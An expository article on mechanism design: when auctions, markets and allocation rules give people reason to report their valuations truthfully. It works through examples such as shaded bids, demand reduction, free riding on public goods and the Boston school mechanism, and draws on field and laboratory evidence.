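# Mechanisms for eliciting truthful preferences through markets and prices

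## What does it mean to report a preference truthfully, and why might people not?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for a shared decision when only the people it affects know the relevant facts. A seller does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder, and a town council does not know what a bridge is worth to each resident. Either can ask, but people may have a reason to answer untruthfully if they expect their answer to change what they get or pay. Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1954 that no procedure could secure an efficient level of public goods such as clean air, because each person would gain by giving "false signals" about how much they wanted them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey for that year's economics prize, traces how later economists made the conjecture precise and found conditions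 under which it fails.

Truthful reports matter in allocating goods because somebody must decide who gets what, and only the people concerned know what they want. They also matter in AI development, where models are trained on people's comparisons of the models' outputs. Those people too may have a reason to slant their answers or give them little thought.

### A buyer who bids low

Suppose Alice and Bob want the same painting. Each writes down a bid without seeing the other's, and the higher bidder wins and pays what they bid. Alice would pay up to 80 dollars for the painting. If she bids 80 and wins, she pays exactly what the painting is worth to her, so she is no better off than if she hadn't bid. If she bids 40, she will win less often, but each win will leave her 40 dollars better off.

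How far below her 80-dollar valuation Alice should bid depends on what she expects Bob to bid. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* works through the case where each bidder thinks the other's valuation is equally likely to be any number in a fixed range, say from 0 to 100 dollars. If Bob bids half his valuation, a bid of b dollars from Alice wins whenever his valuation is below 2b, which happens with probability 2b/100 for b up to 50. Her expected gain is (2b/100) × (80 − b), which is largest at b = 40, where she wins four times in five and expects to gain 32 dollars. Bob can reason the same way, so bidding half is each bidder's best reply to the other. Economists call such a pair of strategies an equilibrium.

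People can also gain by misreporting their preferences outside auctions. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes a mediator who helps one seller and one buyer agree on a price. The object is worth either 0 or 80 dollars to the seller and either 20 or 100 to the buyer, each with even odds. The mediator asks both for their valuations, recommends a sale whenever the buyer's is higher, and sets the price halfway between the two. If the object is worth nothing to the seller and he admits it, he sells for 10 dollars to a buyer who values it at 20 and for 50 to one who values it at 100, an average of 30. If he claims it is worth 80 to him, he loses the sale half the time and sells for 90 the other half, an average of 45. He therefore earns more by lying, even though the lie prevents some sales that would have benefited both sides.

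### Valuations, reports and mechanisms

Person i's valuation of outcome x, written v_i(x), is the amount of money x is worth to i. In the standard model, valuations are private, meaning only i observes v_i and nothing the other participants know would lead i to revise it. A report is whatever i tells the organiser about v_i, true or false.

Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism in 1960 as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. When money changes hands, it helps to split that rule into an outcome rule, which selects x based on everyone's reports, and a payment rule, which sets the amount p_i that each person pays (a negative p_i is money received). For the painting, the outcome rule is that the higher report wins, and the payment rule is that the winner pays their own report and the loser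 pays nothing.

Person i's gain is then

v_i(x) − p_i.

This formula assumes that the value of the outcome and the value of money add up, and that one more dollar matters as much to a person after a large payment as after a small one. Economists call this quasi-linear utility. The assumption is close enough to true for an 80-dollar painting but doubtful for a house, because the price of a house changes how much the buyer has left for everything else. Because valuations are in money, they measure willingness to pay, so a rich bidder may report a higher number than a poor one who would enjoy the painting more.

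The calculations above also assume that when the result is uncertain, people are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain. If Alice were cautious, she would bid somewhat more than 40, accepting a smaller profit if she wins in return for a better chance of winning.

### Two standards of honesty

The phrase "honesty is the best policy" can mean that honesty is best come what may, or that it is best on average if others are honest too. Let v_i be a person's true valuation and v_i′ any false one. Hold the other people's reports fixed, and write x and p_i for the outcome and payment that follow an honest report, x′ and p_i′ for those that follow the false one. A mechanism is strategyproof if

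v_i(x) − p_i ≥ v_i(x′) − p_i′

for every person, every true valuation, every false report and every combination of reports from the others. A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if

E[v_i(x) − p_i] ≥ E[v_i(x′) − p_i′],

where E is the average over the others' valuations, weighted by how likely person i thinks them, on the supposition that the others report honestly. Every strategyproof mechanism with private valuations meets the Bayesian condition too, because an inequality that holds in every case also holds on average.

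The sale of the painting fails both tests. If Bob writes down his true valuation, Alice gains nothing by doing the same, but a bid of $40 beats Bob two times in five and earns her $16 on average.

The sale can keep the same outcome rule, with the higher report winning, but charge the winner half of what they reported. If Bob is honest and Alice reports r dollars, she wins with probability r/100 and pays r/2 if she wins, so her expected gain is (r/100) × (80 − r/2). This is largest at r = 80, her true valuation, where she again expects to gain 32 dollars. Each bidder now does best by being honest if the other is honest, so the sale is Bayesian incentive compatible.

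The rule is still not strategyproof. If Alice learned that Bob had reported 20, she would report 21 and pay 10.50 instead of 40. If she learned that he had reported 90, she would report 91 and pay 45.50 for a painting worth 80 to her. Even without such a leak, whether she reports honestly depends on what she thinks about Bob's values. If she came to believe that no painting is ever worth more than 50 dollars to him, a report of 50 would be sure to win (ties aside) and cost her only 25, so she would have no reason to go higher. Shah's lecture slides explain that under a strategyproof rule, by contrast, participants want to report their true values even when they know everybody else's.

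Myerson's bargaining example has the same weakness even after he repairs it, because the repaired plan works only if the buyer and seller talk to the mediator separately. The mediator always recommends a sale at 50 dollars when both sides report that they are eager to trade, which means a value of 0 for the seller and 100 for the buyer. If only one side reports being eager, the mediator recommends a sale with probability 5/6, at 20 dollars if that side is the seller and 80 if it is the buyer. A seller who values the object at 0 now expects 33.33 dollars whether he lies or not, which is just enough to make honesty a best reply. But if he heard the buyer report being eager before he spoke, lying would bring him 66.67 dollars on average, against 50 for honesty.

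The Bayesian standard gives a designer more mechanisms to choose from, because truthful reporting has to be optimal only on average. But it requires a strong assumption about what participants know, which strategyproof mechanisms don't need. *Equilibrium* (Hartline, 2013) sets out the usual version, the common prior, in which everyone knows the probability distribution from which the valuations come and knows that everyone else knows it.

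### The revelation principle

Charging the winner half of their bid, rather than all of it, led both bidders to bid honestly instead of shading their bids, while the same bidder still won and paid the same price. This is an example of a general result. Under the revelation principle, any outcome that a mechanism achieves in equilibrium can also be achieved by a mechanism in which people report their valuations and honest reporting is an equilibrium. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and several economists independently extended it to the Bayesian setting later in the decade.

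The proof starts with any mechanism and an equilibrium of it, in which a person with valuation v_i sends the message s_i(v_i). It then adds a mediator who asks each person privately for a valuation, sends the message that someone with that valuation would have sent, and carries out whatever the original rules prescribe. If everybody is honest, the outcome and the payments are the same as before. A false report cannot help because, as Myerson remarks, anyone who could gain by lying to the mediator could already have gained by lying to himself. If person i reports v_i′ instead of v_i, the mediator sends s_i(v_i′). But i could have sent that message in the original mechanism and would have done no better than by sending s_i(v_i), since the original strategies were an equilibrium.

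The new mechanism is strategyproof if s_i was the best strategy whatever the others did, and Bayesian incentive compatible if s_i was best only on average against the others' equilibrium strategies. Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025), a set of course notes, gives an example of the strategyproof case. In an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays twice the second-highest bid, each bidder does best to bid half their valuation, whatever the others do. If bidders instead report their valuations to a mediator who bids half for them, the result is a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest reported valuation and honesty is always a best choice.

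The principle is useful mainly because it narrows the search for the best mechanism. The set of conceivable mechanisms is endless, but theorists need to consider only those in which people report their valuations and truthful reporting satisfies one of the two inequalities. The principle also implies that if no truthful mechanism of this kind can produce a given result, no mechanism can produce it in equilibrium.

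Hammond (1993), one of the discoverers of the revelation principle, complained in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies* that people often mistake the necessary condition it provides for a sufficient one. His main worry was that truth-telling is frequently one equilibrium among several, and not always the most plausible. He cites work by Demski and Sappington from 1984, in which two agents who know about each other can move together to an untruthful equilibrium that leaves both better off. Showing that honesty is an equilibrium therefore doesn't show that people will end up there. Eric Maskin, in work on implementation that began in 1977, studied the harder question of when every equilibrium of a mechanism gives an acceptable result.

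The truthful version may also be complicated. The pay-half rule is right for two bidders with valuations spread evenly over a known range. With three bidders, or a different spread, the mediator needs a different formula, and to find it must know what the bidders believe about one another. People may also find it hard to state a full valuation. In an ascending auction they only have to say whether they would still buy at the current price, which the Brown notes suggest may be easier than putting an exact figure on a good. The people who run markets evidently care about other things besides truthfulness. The same notes point out that online advertising auctions, after a decade or so of second-price rules, recently moved to first-price rules, under which bidders have to shade their bids.

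Participants may also fail to see that honesty is in their interest. The proof that it is assumes that they understand the rules, trust the mediator to follow them, and correctly work out their best reply. Hartline calls such foreknowledge "certainly questionable", and participants in laboratory experiments make mistakes even under rules that reward honesty.

### Wants, beliefs and judgements

So far, a truthful report has meant a true statement of what someone wants, but people also state beliefs and judgements of quality. For example, "I would pay 80 dollars for this painting" expresses a preference. "It will fetch 200 dollars next year" expresses a belief, which events will prove right or wrong. "It is well painted" is a judgement of quality, based on a standard the speaker believes others share. A person can sincerely judge a painting excellent without wanting it.

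The difference matters because each needs a different check. Next year's sale will test the belief. Other competent judges can dispute the judgement, though they may disagree about the standard as well as the painting. No outside fact can confirm the preference, so an organiser can only watch what Alice chooses when she has to give something up for it, which is why so much of mechanism design concerns payments.

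In practice the categories overlap. If Alice means to resell the painting, her 80 dollars is largely a forecast, and Bob's bid is evidence that should make her revise it. Her valuation is then no longer private in the sense defined above. Nisan gives the extreme case of bonds, which will be worth the same to every buyer, though no buyer yet knows how much. If all bid their own estimates, the winner is likely to be someone who guessed too high. Nisan warns that most of the results in his chapter no longer hold when valuations depend on each other in this way.

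False reports also have different causes. Alice bids 40 strategically. She knows that the painting is worth 80 to her, but the payment rule makes it profitable to bid less. Another bidder might submit the same bid by mistake, because he misread the rules or never thought hard about what the painting is worth to him. A better payment rule removes Alice's reason to underbid. It doesn't help a bidder who misread the rules, who may need a clearer explanation, and it helps one who hasn't thought hard about the painting's value only if the reward for accuracy is worth the effort of thinking.

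## Do competitive prices make traders reveal what goods are worth to them?

Most shops post a price instead of asking customers for a valuation. Suppose a shop sells prints of a painting for 30 dollars each. If Alice buys one, she shows that a print is worth at least 30 dollars to her. If Bob sees the price and leaves, he shows that a print is worth no more than 30 dollars to him. Neither can gain by pretending, because the price stays at 30 dollars whatever they do.

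Economists call traders price takers if they treat prices as unaffected by their own trades. A price taker who buys three prints at 30 dollars each shows that the third is worth at least 30 dollars to her and that a fourth is worth at most 30. Her purchases put no upper limit on what the first print is worth to her, so they reveal much less than her full valuation.

Even this limited information can be enough to allocate goods to the people who value them most. Prices form a competitive equilibrium when everyone buys and sells what they like best at those prices and supply equals demand. Suppose three concert tickets are for sale and five people each want one, valuing it at $90, $70, $50, $35 and $10. At any price between $35 and $50, only the three people who value a ticket most want to buy, so supply equals demand without anyone having to state their valuation.

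Any competitive equilibrium among price takers is efficient, which means that no other allocation would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. To see why, suppose one did. Anyone better off under it would be getting goods they couldn't afford at the equilibrium prices, since otherwise they would have bought them. Everyone else's goods would cost at least what they could spend, since otherwise they could have afforded something slightly better. The new allocation would then cost more in total than all the goods in the economy, which is impossible because it only shares out those same goods.

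### Prices as messages

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought the most important thing about prices was how little people need to know to act on them. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued against central planning. He pointed out that much of what a planner would need to know is local and temporary, such as that a ship is half empty or a machine is idle. Such facts are lost when they are combined into statistics, so the people on the spot have to make the decisions. But they also need to know how their decisions fit with everybody else's.

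In Hayek's example, a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of tin fails. The price rises, and people who use tin economise on it. They don't need to know which happened, or where. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never heard of the original cause. Hayek compared the price system to "a system of telecommunications" that lets producers watch a few pointers, as an engineer watches dials. He claimed only that people moved in the right direction without anyone ordering them to, not that the adjustments were perfect.

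Leonid Hurwicz set out to express this debate mathematically. He defined a mechanism as a system of messages, which covered both markets and planning boards, so economists could ask which of them needed the smallest messages. In *The Informational Size of Message Spaces*, Mount and Reiter (1974) answered the question for exchange economies, in which people start with fixed stocks of goods and trade them. The process works as if an organiser proposed a message and each person checked it against what they know about themselves. If everyone accepts the message, it determines the trades, and nobody needs to know anyone else's preferences.

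For a competitive market, the message is a list of prices together with a list of trades, and each person checks that their own trade is the best they can afford. With K people and L goods, the length of this message is easy to work out:

- Only relative prices matter, so L − 1 prices are enough.
- Each person's purchases must cost as much as their sales bring in, so L − 1 quantities fix that person's trade.
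- The last person's trade follows from everyone else's, so only K − 1 people's trades need listing.

The total is (L − 1) + (K − 1)(L − 1), which equals K(L − 1). For 100 people and 10 goods, that is 900 numbers. Mount and Reiter proved that no process in which people check messages privately can guarantee efficient trades with a smaller message. Their proof needed some technical conditions, because otherwise a single number with endless digits could encode any amount of information.

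Jordan (1982) went further in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, showing that, under somewhat stronger conditions, the competitive process is the only one that works with messages this small and leaves nobody worse off than they started. He compares it with a rule that picks the trades that maximise a particular measure of total welfare without making anyone worse off. That rule needs KL numbers, or 1,000 in the example above.

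The proviso that nobody ends up worse off matters because, without it, other processes can do as well as the competitive one. Jordan describes a process in which people double the weight they give to one good, and the competitive process then runs on the altered preferences. For the class of preferences he starts from, the result is still efficient and the messages are no longer than in the ordinary competitive process, but some people may lose by taking part.

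These theorems support Hayek, but they measure only the message that confirms an equilibrium, which may be much shorter than the exchange needed to find one. They also assume that people check the message honestly. Mount and Reiter acknowledge in a footnote that incentives are closely tied to information, but say they separate the two for "analytical convenience". Assuming honesty is reasonable for Hayek's tin users if each is too small to move the price of tin. A firm that bought half the world's tin would have a reason to understate its demand.

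Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, describe a market in which people can take advantage of their effect on prices. Everyone gives the organiser a schedule of how much they would buy or sell at each price, and the organiser works out the competitive equilibrium for those schedules. A person who submits an honest schedule can't end up worse off than without trade and will usually gain. If everyone is honest, the outcome is efficient. But people who choose their schedules strategically can reach an equilibrium far from the competitive outcome, even though in a large economy each of them usually has little to gain from misreporting.

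### Hurwicz's impossibility theorem

Hurwicz showed in 1972 that the problem extends beyond competitive prices. In exchange economies, no mechanism can be strategyproof, always produce an efficient outcome and leave every participant at least as well off as before trading. Economists call the last requirement voluntary participation, because people who expected to lose would stay away.

Schwartz's (2016) lecture slides, *Information in networked world*, state the theorem for two or more traders and two or more goods. It covers private goods that people can divide freely, with ordinary preferences, and assumes that nobody's consumption affects anybody else. The mechanism has to work for every economy of this kind, so the theorem does not rule out an honest, efficient rule for some narrower class.

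Any two of the three requirements are easy to meet together:

- A rule that forbids all trade is strategyproof and harms nobody, but it wastes the gains from trade.
- A rule that gives everything to one person chosen in advance is strategyproof and efficient, but the others lose what they had.
- The competitive equilibrium for people's reported preferences is efficient and voluntary if they are honest, but they may gain by lying.

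A small example shows why all three conflict. A farmer has 10 litres of wine, and his neighbour has 100 silver coins and no wine. The farmer values each litre at 2 coins and the neighbour values each at 8. As long as the farmer has wine and the neighbour has coins, both gain by swapping another litre for, say, 5 coins. Efficiency and voluntary participation therefore require the neighbour to buy all the wine for a total of 20 to 80 coins.

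Suppose the mechanism sets the payment at 50 coins when both are honest. If the neighbour claims to value the wine at only 3 coins a litre, the mechanism must still give him all of it, because 3 is more than 2. But it can't charge him more than 30 coins, since a person who really valued the wine at 3 would refuse to pay more, so lying saves him at least 20 coins. The farmer can gain in the same way by claiming that each litre is worth 7 coins to him, which raises the payment to at least 70.

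Changing the payment doesn't help, because no single payment removes both traders' reason to lie. The neighbour can claim a valuation as close to 2 coins as he likes, so he has a reason to lie unless an honest report already gets him the wine for 20. The farmer can claim a valuation as close to 8 as he likes, so he has a reason to lie unless an honest report already brings him 80. Schwartz compares the problem to haggling with a car dealer, where showing how much you want the car weakens your position.

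Later work has mostly confirmed that the problem is hard to avoid. *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* (2025) reports that research since Hurwicz on economies with several goods and standard preferences has yielded "predominantly negative results". *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences* (2025) cites a 2023 article by Thomson that reports an impossibility for linear preferences, the kind the farmer and his neighbour have.

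There are exceptions when the problem is simple enough. Suppose three workers must share 12 hours of overtime. Their ideal amounts are 2, 5 and 9 hours, and each dislikes getting more or less than their ideal. The uniform rule sets a common cap so that the hours add up to 12. The cap here is 5, so the workers get 2, 5 and 5 hours. The worker who wants 9 hours can't raise the cap by asking for more, and the other two already have what they want. The rule is strategyproof and efficient. But *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* proves that, under more general preferences, no strategyproof and efficient rule for dividing a single good can also guarantee everyone a result at least as good as an equal share.

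### Hiding demand for a second unit

The same conflict arises in auctions of several identical goods at a single price. In one example, two units are for sale, the two highest bids win, and each winner pays the highest rejected bid for every unit won. Buyer A values a first unit at $10 and a second at $8. Buyer B wants only one unit and values it at $6.

If both are honest, the bids are 10, 8 and 6. A wins both units at 6 dollars each and gains 18 − 12 = 6 dollars. If A hides the second valuation and bids only 10 for one unit, each buyer wins one. No bid has lost, so the price is zero, and A gains 10 dollars. The total value of the units to the winners falls from 18 to 16 dollars, and the seller's revenue falls from 12 dollars to zero.

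A's bid for the second unit raises the price of the first. Buying the second unit, which is worth 8 dollars to A, therefore costs 12 dollars: 6 for the unit itself and another 6 on the first unit. Bidding slightly below 8 would make no difference, because A would still win both units at 6. A gains only by bidding below 4 for the second unit. Economists call this kind of underbidding demand reduction.

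A bidder's bid for a first unit never sets the price that bidder pays, because a bidder whose highest bid loses wins nothing. If everyone wants only one unit, honest bidding is therefore the best choice for everyone. William Vickrey proved this in 1961 and warned in his next paragraph that the result fails when people want several units. *Demand Reduction in Multiunit Auctions* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2000) recounts that many economists overlooked the warning and recommended uniform prices for sales such as auctions of government debt.

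List and Lucking-Reiley tested whether real bidders reduce their demand. At a sports-card show in Orlando in June 1998, they ran 164 auctions, each with two bidders and two identical cards. Half used a uniform price, as in the example. The other half used Vickrey's format, in which a bidder's own bids never set the price they pay, so bidders do best by bidding honestly on both cards. Each bidder took part in only one auction, after working through a practice sheet. The cards had a book value of $3 or $70, and the bidders were professional dealers or ordinary visitors.

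Theory predicts that second bids should be lower under the uniform price and first bids should be the same. For the two 70-dollar cards, the results were:

| Card and bidders | Result | Vickrey format | Uniform price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barry Sanders, visitors | Average first bid | $51.82 | $62.35 |
| | Average second bid | $28.82 | $16.62 |
| | Auctions in which each bidder won one card | 55.9% | 85.3% |
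| Cal Ripken, dealers | Average first bid | $49.60 | $62.67 |
| | Average second bid | $41.77 | $30.60 |
| | Auctions in which each bidder won one card | 23.3% | 86.7% |

Second bids for these cards were 11 to 12 dollars lower under the uniform price, and both differences were statistically significant. Second bids for the 3-dollar cards were slightly lower, but not significantly. Bidders may have thought such a cheap card wasn't worth the trouble of working out a strategy. Across all the auctions, the two bidders split the cards 65.2 percent of the time under the uniform price and 41.5 percent under Vickrey's format, so the underbidding was large enough to change who won the cards.

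Contrary to prediction, first bids for the 70-dollar cards were about 11 to 13 dollars higher under the uniform price, and List and Lucking-Reiley knew of no theory that explained it. These higher bids may also help explain why the two formats brought in similar revenue. List and Lucking-Reiley couldn't observe what the cards were worth to the bidders, so they couldn't tell whether people were overbidding in one format or underbidding in the other. For the same reason, the extra splits are only indirect evidence that cards went to the wrong people.

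A laboratory experiment by Kagel and Levin, described by List and Lucking-Reiley, avoids this difficulty because the experimenters set what each unit was worth. A person who wanted two units bid against computers that bid for one each, and again people bid less for the second unit under a uniform price. When bids were sealed, they also tended to bid too much for both units, even though the instructions warned that bidding above their valuations could never raise their profits. An ascending version of the auction removed the overbidding and made the demand reduction more striking.

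Sellers can likewise overstate their costs to raise the price, as generators did in a study by Catherine Wolfram of electricity auctions in England and Wales, cited by List and Lucking-Reiley. With more competitors, any one bidder has less influence on the price. *Demand reduction in a multi-unit auctions with varying numbers of bidders* (Reiley, List and Engelbrecht-Wiggans, 2004) reports more auctions of Cal Ripken cards, in which demand reduction became much smaller and harder to detect as the number of bidders grew.

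### Prices for goods that everyone shares

Competition helps much less with public goods, which everybody enjoys whether or not they pay. Buyers of prints all face one price and choose different quantities, whereas people on the same street all get the same lighting. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl therefore proposed in 1919 that each person should face a different price for the same quantity. These personal prices have to add up to the cost of the good, and each person has to want the same quantity as the others at their own price. If everyone treats their Lindahl price as given, the outcome is efficient, as in a competitive market.

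Suppose a street lamp costs 90 dollars and three residents value it at 60, 40 and 20 dollars. Together they value it at 120, so it is worth buying. The council can cover the cost by charging each resident three-quarters of their valuation, or 45, 30 and 15 dollars. At those prices, all three want the lamp.

But the council has to ask for the valuations before it can set the prices. If the first resident claims that the lamp is worth only 30 dollars to her, the stated valuations add up to 90, just enough to cover the cost. She then pays 30 dollars instead of 45, and her neighbours pay the full 40 and 20 dollars that the lamp is worth to them. If all three residents claim half their true valuations, the total is only 60 dollars, and the council doesn't install the lamp.

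This is free riding, the problem behind Samuelson's 1954 conjecture about public goods. The problem gets worse with more people. A buyer in a large market for prints has almost no effect on the price, but each Lindahl price has only one buyer, who can always lower it by reporting a lower valuation. On a long street, one resident's understatement is also unlikely to stop the council from buying the lamp.

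Other ways of charging for public goods can make honesty the best choice, but they have their own drawbacks. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a 1990 result by Mailath and Postlewaite in which the chance that a project gets funded falls towards zero as the group grows, if participation is voluntary and the project needs unanimous agreement. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the project could make them all better off.

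The Academy suggests that there may be historical evidence of the same effect. French villages required unanimity to enclose open fields or drain marshes. English villages had no such requirement and made these improvements much earlier, which may partly explain why farm productivity grew faster in England than in France between 1600 and 1800.

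## How large must a market be before misreporting stops paying?

With private goods, unlike public ones, a larger group usually makes lying less profitable.

Suppose n buyers submit demand schedules for coffee, and sellers bring 4 kilos per buyer. Each buyer values coffee at 10 dollars a kilo at first, and this value falls by a dollar with each additional kilo. At price p, each buyer therefore wants 10 − p kilos. If everyone reports honestly, the price is 6 dollars, and each buyer takes 4 kilos and gains 8 dollars.

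Now suppose one buyer asks for d kilos less than she wants at every price. The price falls by d/n dollars, which saves her about 4d/n dollars on her purchases. But she also goes without nearly d kilos that were worth slightly more to her than they cost, and this loses her about d²/2 dollars. Her best choice of d is about 4/n, which gains her about 8/n² dollars. The exact figures are:

| Number of buyers | Best understatement | Gain from it |
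|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.67 kilos | $2.67 |
| 10 | 0.40 kilos | $0.08 |
| 100 | 0.04 kilos | $0.0008 |

With two buyers, lying raises her gain by a third. With a hundred, it earns her less than a tenth of a cent.

Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, proved a general result of this kind. When people trade at competitive equilibrium prices, the amount any one of them can gain by announcing a false demand goes to zero as the number of people grows, under either of two conditions. The first is that the economy grows by replication, like the coffee market, where every new buyer is a copy of the others and comes with another 4 kilos. The second is that the growing economy approaches a limiting economy in which equilibrium prices are continuous, so that a slight change in what people want or own changes prices only slightly. Without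 some such condition, a single report might still make the price jump from one level to another.

Their theorem concerns one person's gain and doesn't address what happens when everybody understates their demand a little. *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* (2013) credits Jackson and Manelli with showing that, under some regularity conditions, the equilibrium allocations in a large market are close to the competitive ones even when people report strategically.

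Some limits on the gain from lying hold in markets of any size. In a Fisher market, buyers spend fixed budgets on a fixed stock of goods and have no other use for the money. According to *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016), a lie in such a market can at most double a buyer's utility if the goods are perfect substitutes or the buyer needs them in fixed proportions. If buyers spend fixed shares of their budget on each good, a lie can raise utility by at most about 44 percent. But when people trade goods they already own, there may be several competitive equilibria, and the gain can be much larger if honesty leads to an equilibrium that is bad for the trader and a lie leads to a good one.

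### How fast the gain shrinks

In a double auction, buyers submit bids, sellers submit asking prices, and the organiser sets a price at which stated demand equals stated supply. In *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994) studied such an auction with m buyers and m sellers who know their own valuations but not each other's. They proved that in any equilibrium a trader misreports by at most some constant divided by m, and that the resulting inefficiency is at most some constant divided by m².

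The inefficiency shrinks faster than the misreports because small misreports block only the least valuable trades. If everyone misreports by about 1/m, a trade fails only if it would have given the two sides a combined gain of about 1/m or less. Only a handful of traders are that close to the margin, however large the market, so the total loss is around 1/m. The total gains from trade grow in proportion to m, so the share lost is around 1/m².

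An earlier version of *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* compares the double auction with two other ways of organising a market with m traders on each side. Fixing a price in advance causes an inefficiency of about 1/√m, and charging buyers more than sellers receive causes one of about 1/m. Both can make honesty every trader's best choice. With 100 traders on each side, and ignoring constants, the inefficiencies are about 1/10 for the fixed price, 1/100 for the two prices and 1/10,000 for the double auction. In a large market, a mechanism that allows a little misreporting may therefore be much more efficient than one that prevents it.

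These results assume that traders' valuations are independent of each other, which is doubtful for goods subject to fashion or common news. *Efficiency of large double auctions* (Cripps and Swinkels, 2006) allows correlated valuations, trade in several units, and a random number of participants. It assumes only "a little independence", which roughly means that nobody's valuation is entirely predictable from everyone else's. Inefficiency then disappears at a rate of 1/n^(2−α), where α can be any positive number, however small, so the rate is almost as fast as before. The result covers every equilibrium except trivial ones, such as when nobody trades because buyers all bid nothing and sellers all ask too much.

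Increasing the size of a market does much less for mechanisms that have to be exactly strategyproof. *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange* (Córdoba and Hammond, 1998) starts from an idealised economy with a continuum of people, where nobody affects prices. Competitive equilibrium there is strategyproof, efficient and voluntary. For finite economies, however, Barberà and Jackson had shown that, under some further conditions such as treating people alike, a voluntary and strategyproof rule can let people trade only in proportions fixed beforehand. The exchange rate can't respond to how much people want to trade, so the outcome remains inefficient however many people take part.

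Córdoba and Hammond accept a small chance of manipulation. They divide the traders into two groups and base each group's prices on the other group's reports. One extra person absorbs any mismatch between purchases and sales. As the economy grows, the probability that anybody could gain by lying when the others are honest goes to zero.

### Strategyproofness in the large

Economists had used many different definitions of "almost strategyproof" before Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, proposed one that they could apply to auctions, schools and labour markets alike. Consider a mechanism with n participants. Let g_n(v, r, m) be the average gain of a person with valuation v who reports r, when the other n − 1 reports come independently from a probability distribution m. The mechanism is strategyproof in the large if, for every full-support distribution m and every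 ε > 0, there is a size n₀ such that

g_n(v, v, m) ≥ g_n(v, r, m) − ε

for every n ≥ n₀, every true valuation v and every report r. Full support means that every possible valuation has some chance of appearing. If the mechanism doesn't use money, the gain is simply how much the person values the outcome.

The definition relaxes strategyproofness in two ways. First, a truthful report only has to do within ε as well as the best report, and only once the market is large enough. The required size n₀ depends on ε and m, so no single number of participants counts as "large". Second, a truthful report only has to do well on average over the others' reports, whereas strategyproofness requires it to be best against every combination of them. Azevedo and Budish in effect assume that people in a large market have a rough idea of what others want but don't know exactly what each will report.

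The definition is still stricter than Bayesian incentive compatibility in one respect, because honesty must be nearly optimal for every full-support distribution. A participant who misjudges a school's popularity, or has no idea of it, can safely tell the truth.

Suppose you and 100 other people each toss a coin. Your toss decides which side gets the majority only if the others split 50–50, which happens about 8 percent of the time. With 10,000 others, it happens about 0.8 percent of the time. Similarly, one person's report may affect a market price a great deal in a few cases, but those cases become rare as the market grows.

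A mechanism is envy-free if no participant would rather have somebody else's outcome, whatever the reports. If you imitate another person's report, you can gain in only two ways: by getting that person's outcome, or by changing the overall pattern of reports and so the prices. Envy-freeness rules out the first gain, and the second vanishes as the market grows. Azevedo and Budish prove that an envy-free mechanism is therefore strategyproof in the large, and that the gain from lying shrinks at a rate of nearly 1/√n or faster. If people envy only those who drew a better number in a tie-breaking lottery, the mechanism is still strategyproof in the large, but the guaranteed rate is only about 1/n^(1/4).

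### Which mechanisms pass

A uniform-price auction is envy-free because every bidder faces the same price and gets what they say they want at that price. In a pay-as-bid auction, a bidder who won at 10 dollars would envy one who won at 7.

Suppose bidders in a pay-as-bid auction know that the clearing price, the lowest price at which a bid wins, will be near $6. A bidder who values a unit at $10 and bids $10 will win but gain nothing. If he bids $6.10, he will almost certainly still win and gain $3.90 a unit. This gain doesn't depend on moving the price, so a million more bidders wouldn't remove his reason to lie. Under a uniform price of $6, he would pay $6 whether he bid $10 or $6.10, so he might as well bid $10.

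Azevedo and Budish sort many other mechanisms in this way:

| What people are sharing out | Strategyproof in the large | Manipulable at any size |
|---|---|---|
| Several identical units | Uniform-price auction | Pay-as-bid auction |
| Goods traded among many buyers and sellers | Double auction, competitive equilibrium | |
| One place each, such as at a school | Probabilistic serial | Boston mechanism |
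| Several places each, such as on courses | Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes | Bidding-points auction, Harvard Business School draft |
| Jobs, where both sides have preferences | Deferred acceptance | Priority matching |

The Boston mechanism gives each school's places first to the children who ranked it first, then considers second choices. Suppose a family values school A at 10, school B at 8 and any other school at 0. If they rank A first, they have a one-in-four chance of a place there, and if they miss it, B is already full. If they rank B first, they have a nine-in-ten chance of a place at B. Ranking truthfully therefore has an expected value of 2.5, compared with 7.2 for ranking B first. These odds depend on the number of applicants per place, so the gain from misreporting can be as large in a big city as in a village.

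Deferred acceptance makes every acceptance provisional. In a market for hospital jobs, for instance, doctors apply to their favourite hospital, which holds the best applicants so far and rejects the rest. Rejected doctors apply to their next choice, and a hospital can drop someone if a better applicant turns up. A doctor loses nothing by trying for a popular hospital first, so doctors do best by ranking hospitals honestly in a market of any size. Hospitals can sometimes gain by misreporting, but their incentive to do so shrinks as the market grows.

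In a bidding-points auction, students divide a fixed number of points among the courses they want, and the highest bids win. If a student's favourite course is unpopular, she wastes points by bidding what it is worth to her. She does better by bidding just enough to get in and spending the rest on courses with more competition. To do this, she again needs only a rough idea of how popular each course is.

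The classification fits the field evidence that Azevedo and Budish review. Studies of government bond sales found that bidders underbid considerably in pay-as-bid auctions but negligibly in uniform-price ones, even with as few as 13 bidders. Under the Boston mechanism, some parents ranked schools strategically, while others used their top choices on popular schools they had little chance of getting. In extreme cases, those parents' children got into none of the schools they listed. In the bidding-points auction, students sometimes won none of the courses they bid for.

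However, a mechanism that passes the test may still work badly in a small market, as List and Lucking-Reiley's two-bidder card auctions showed.

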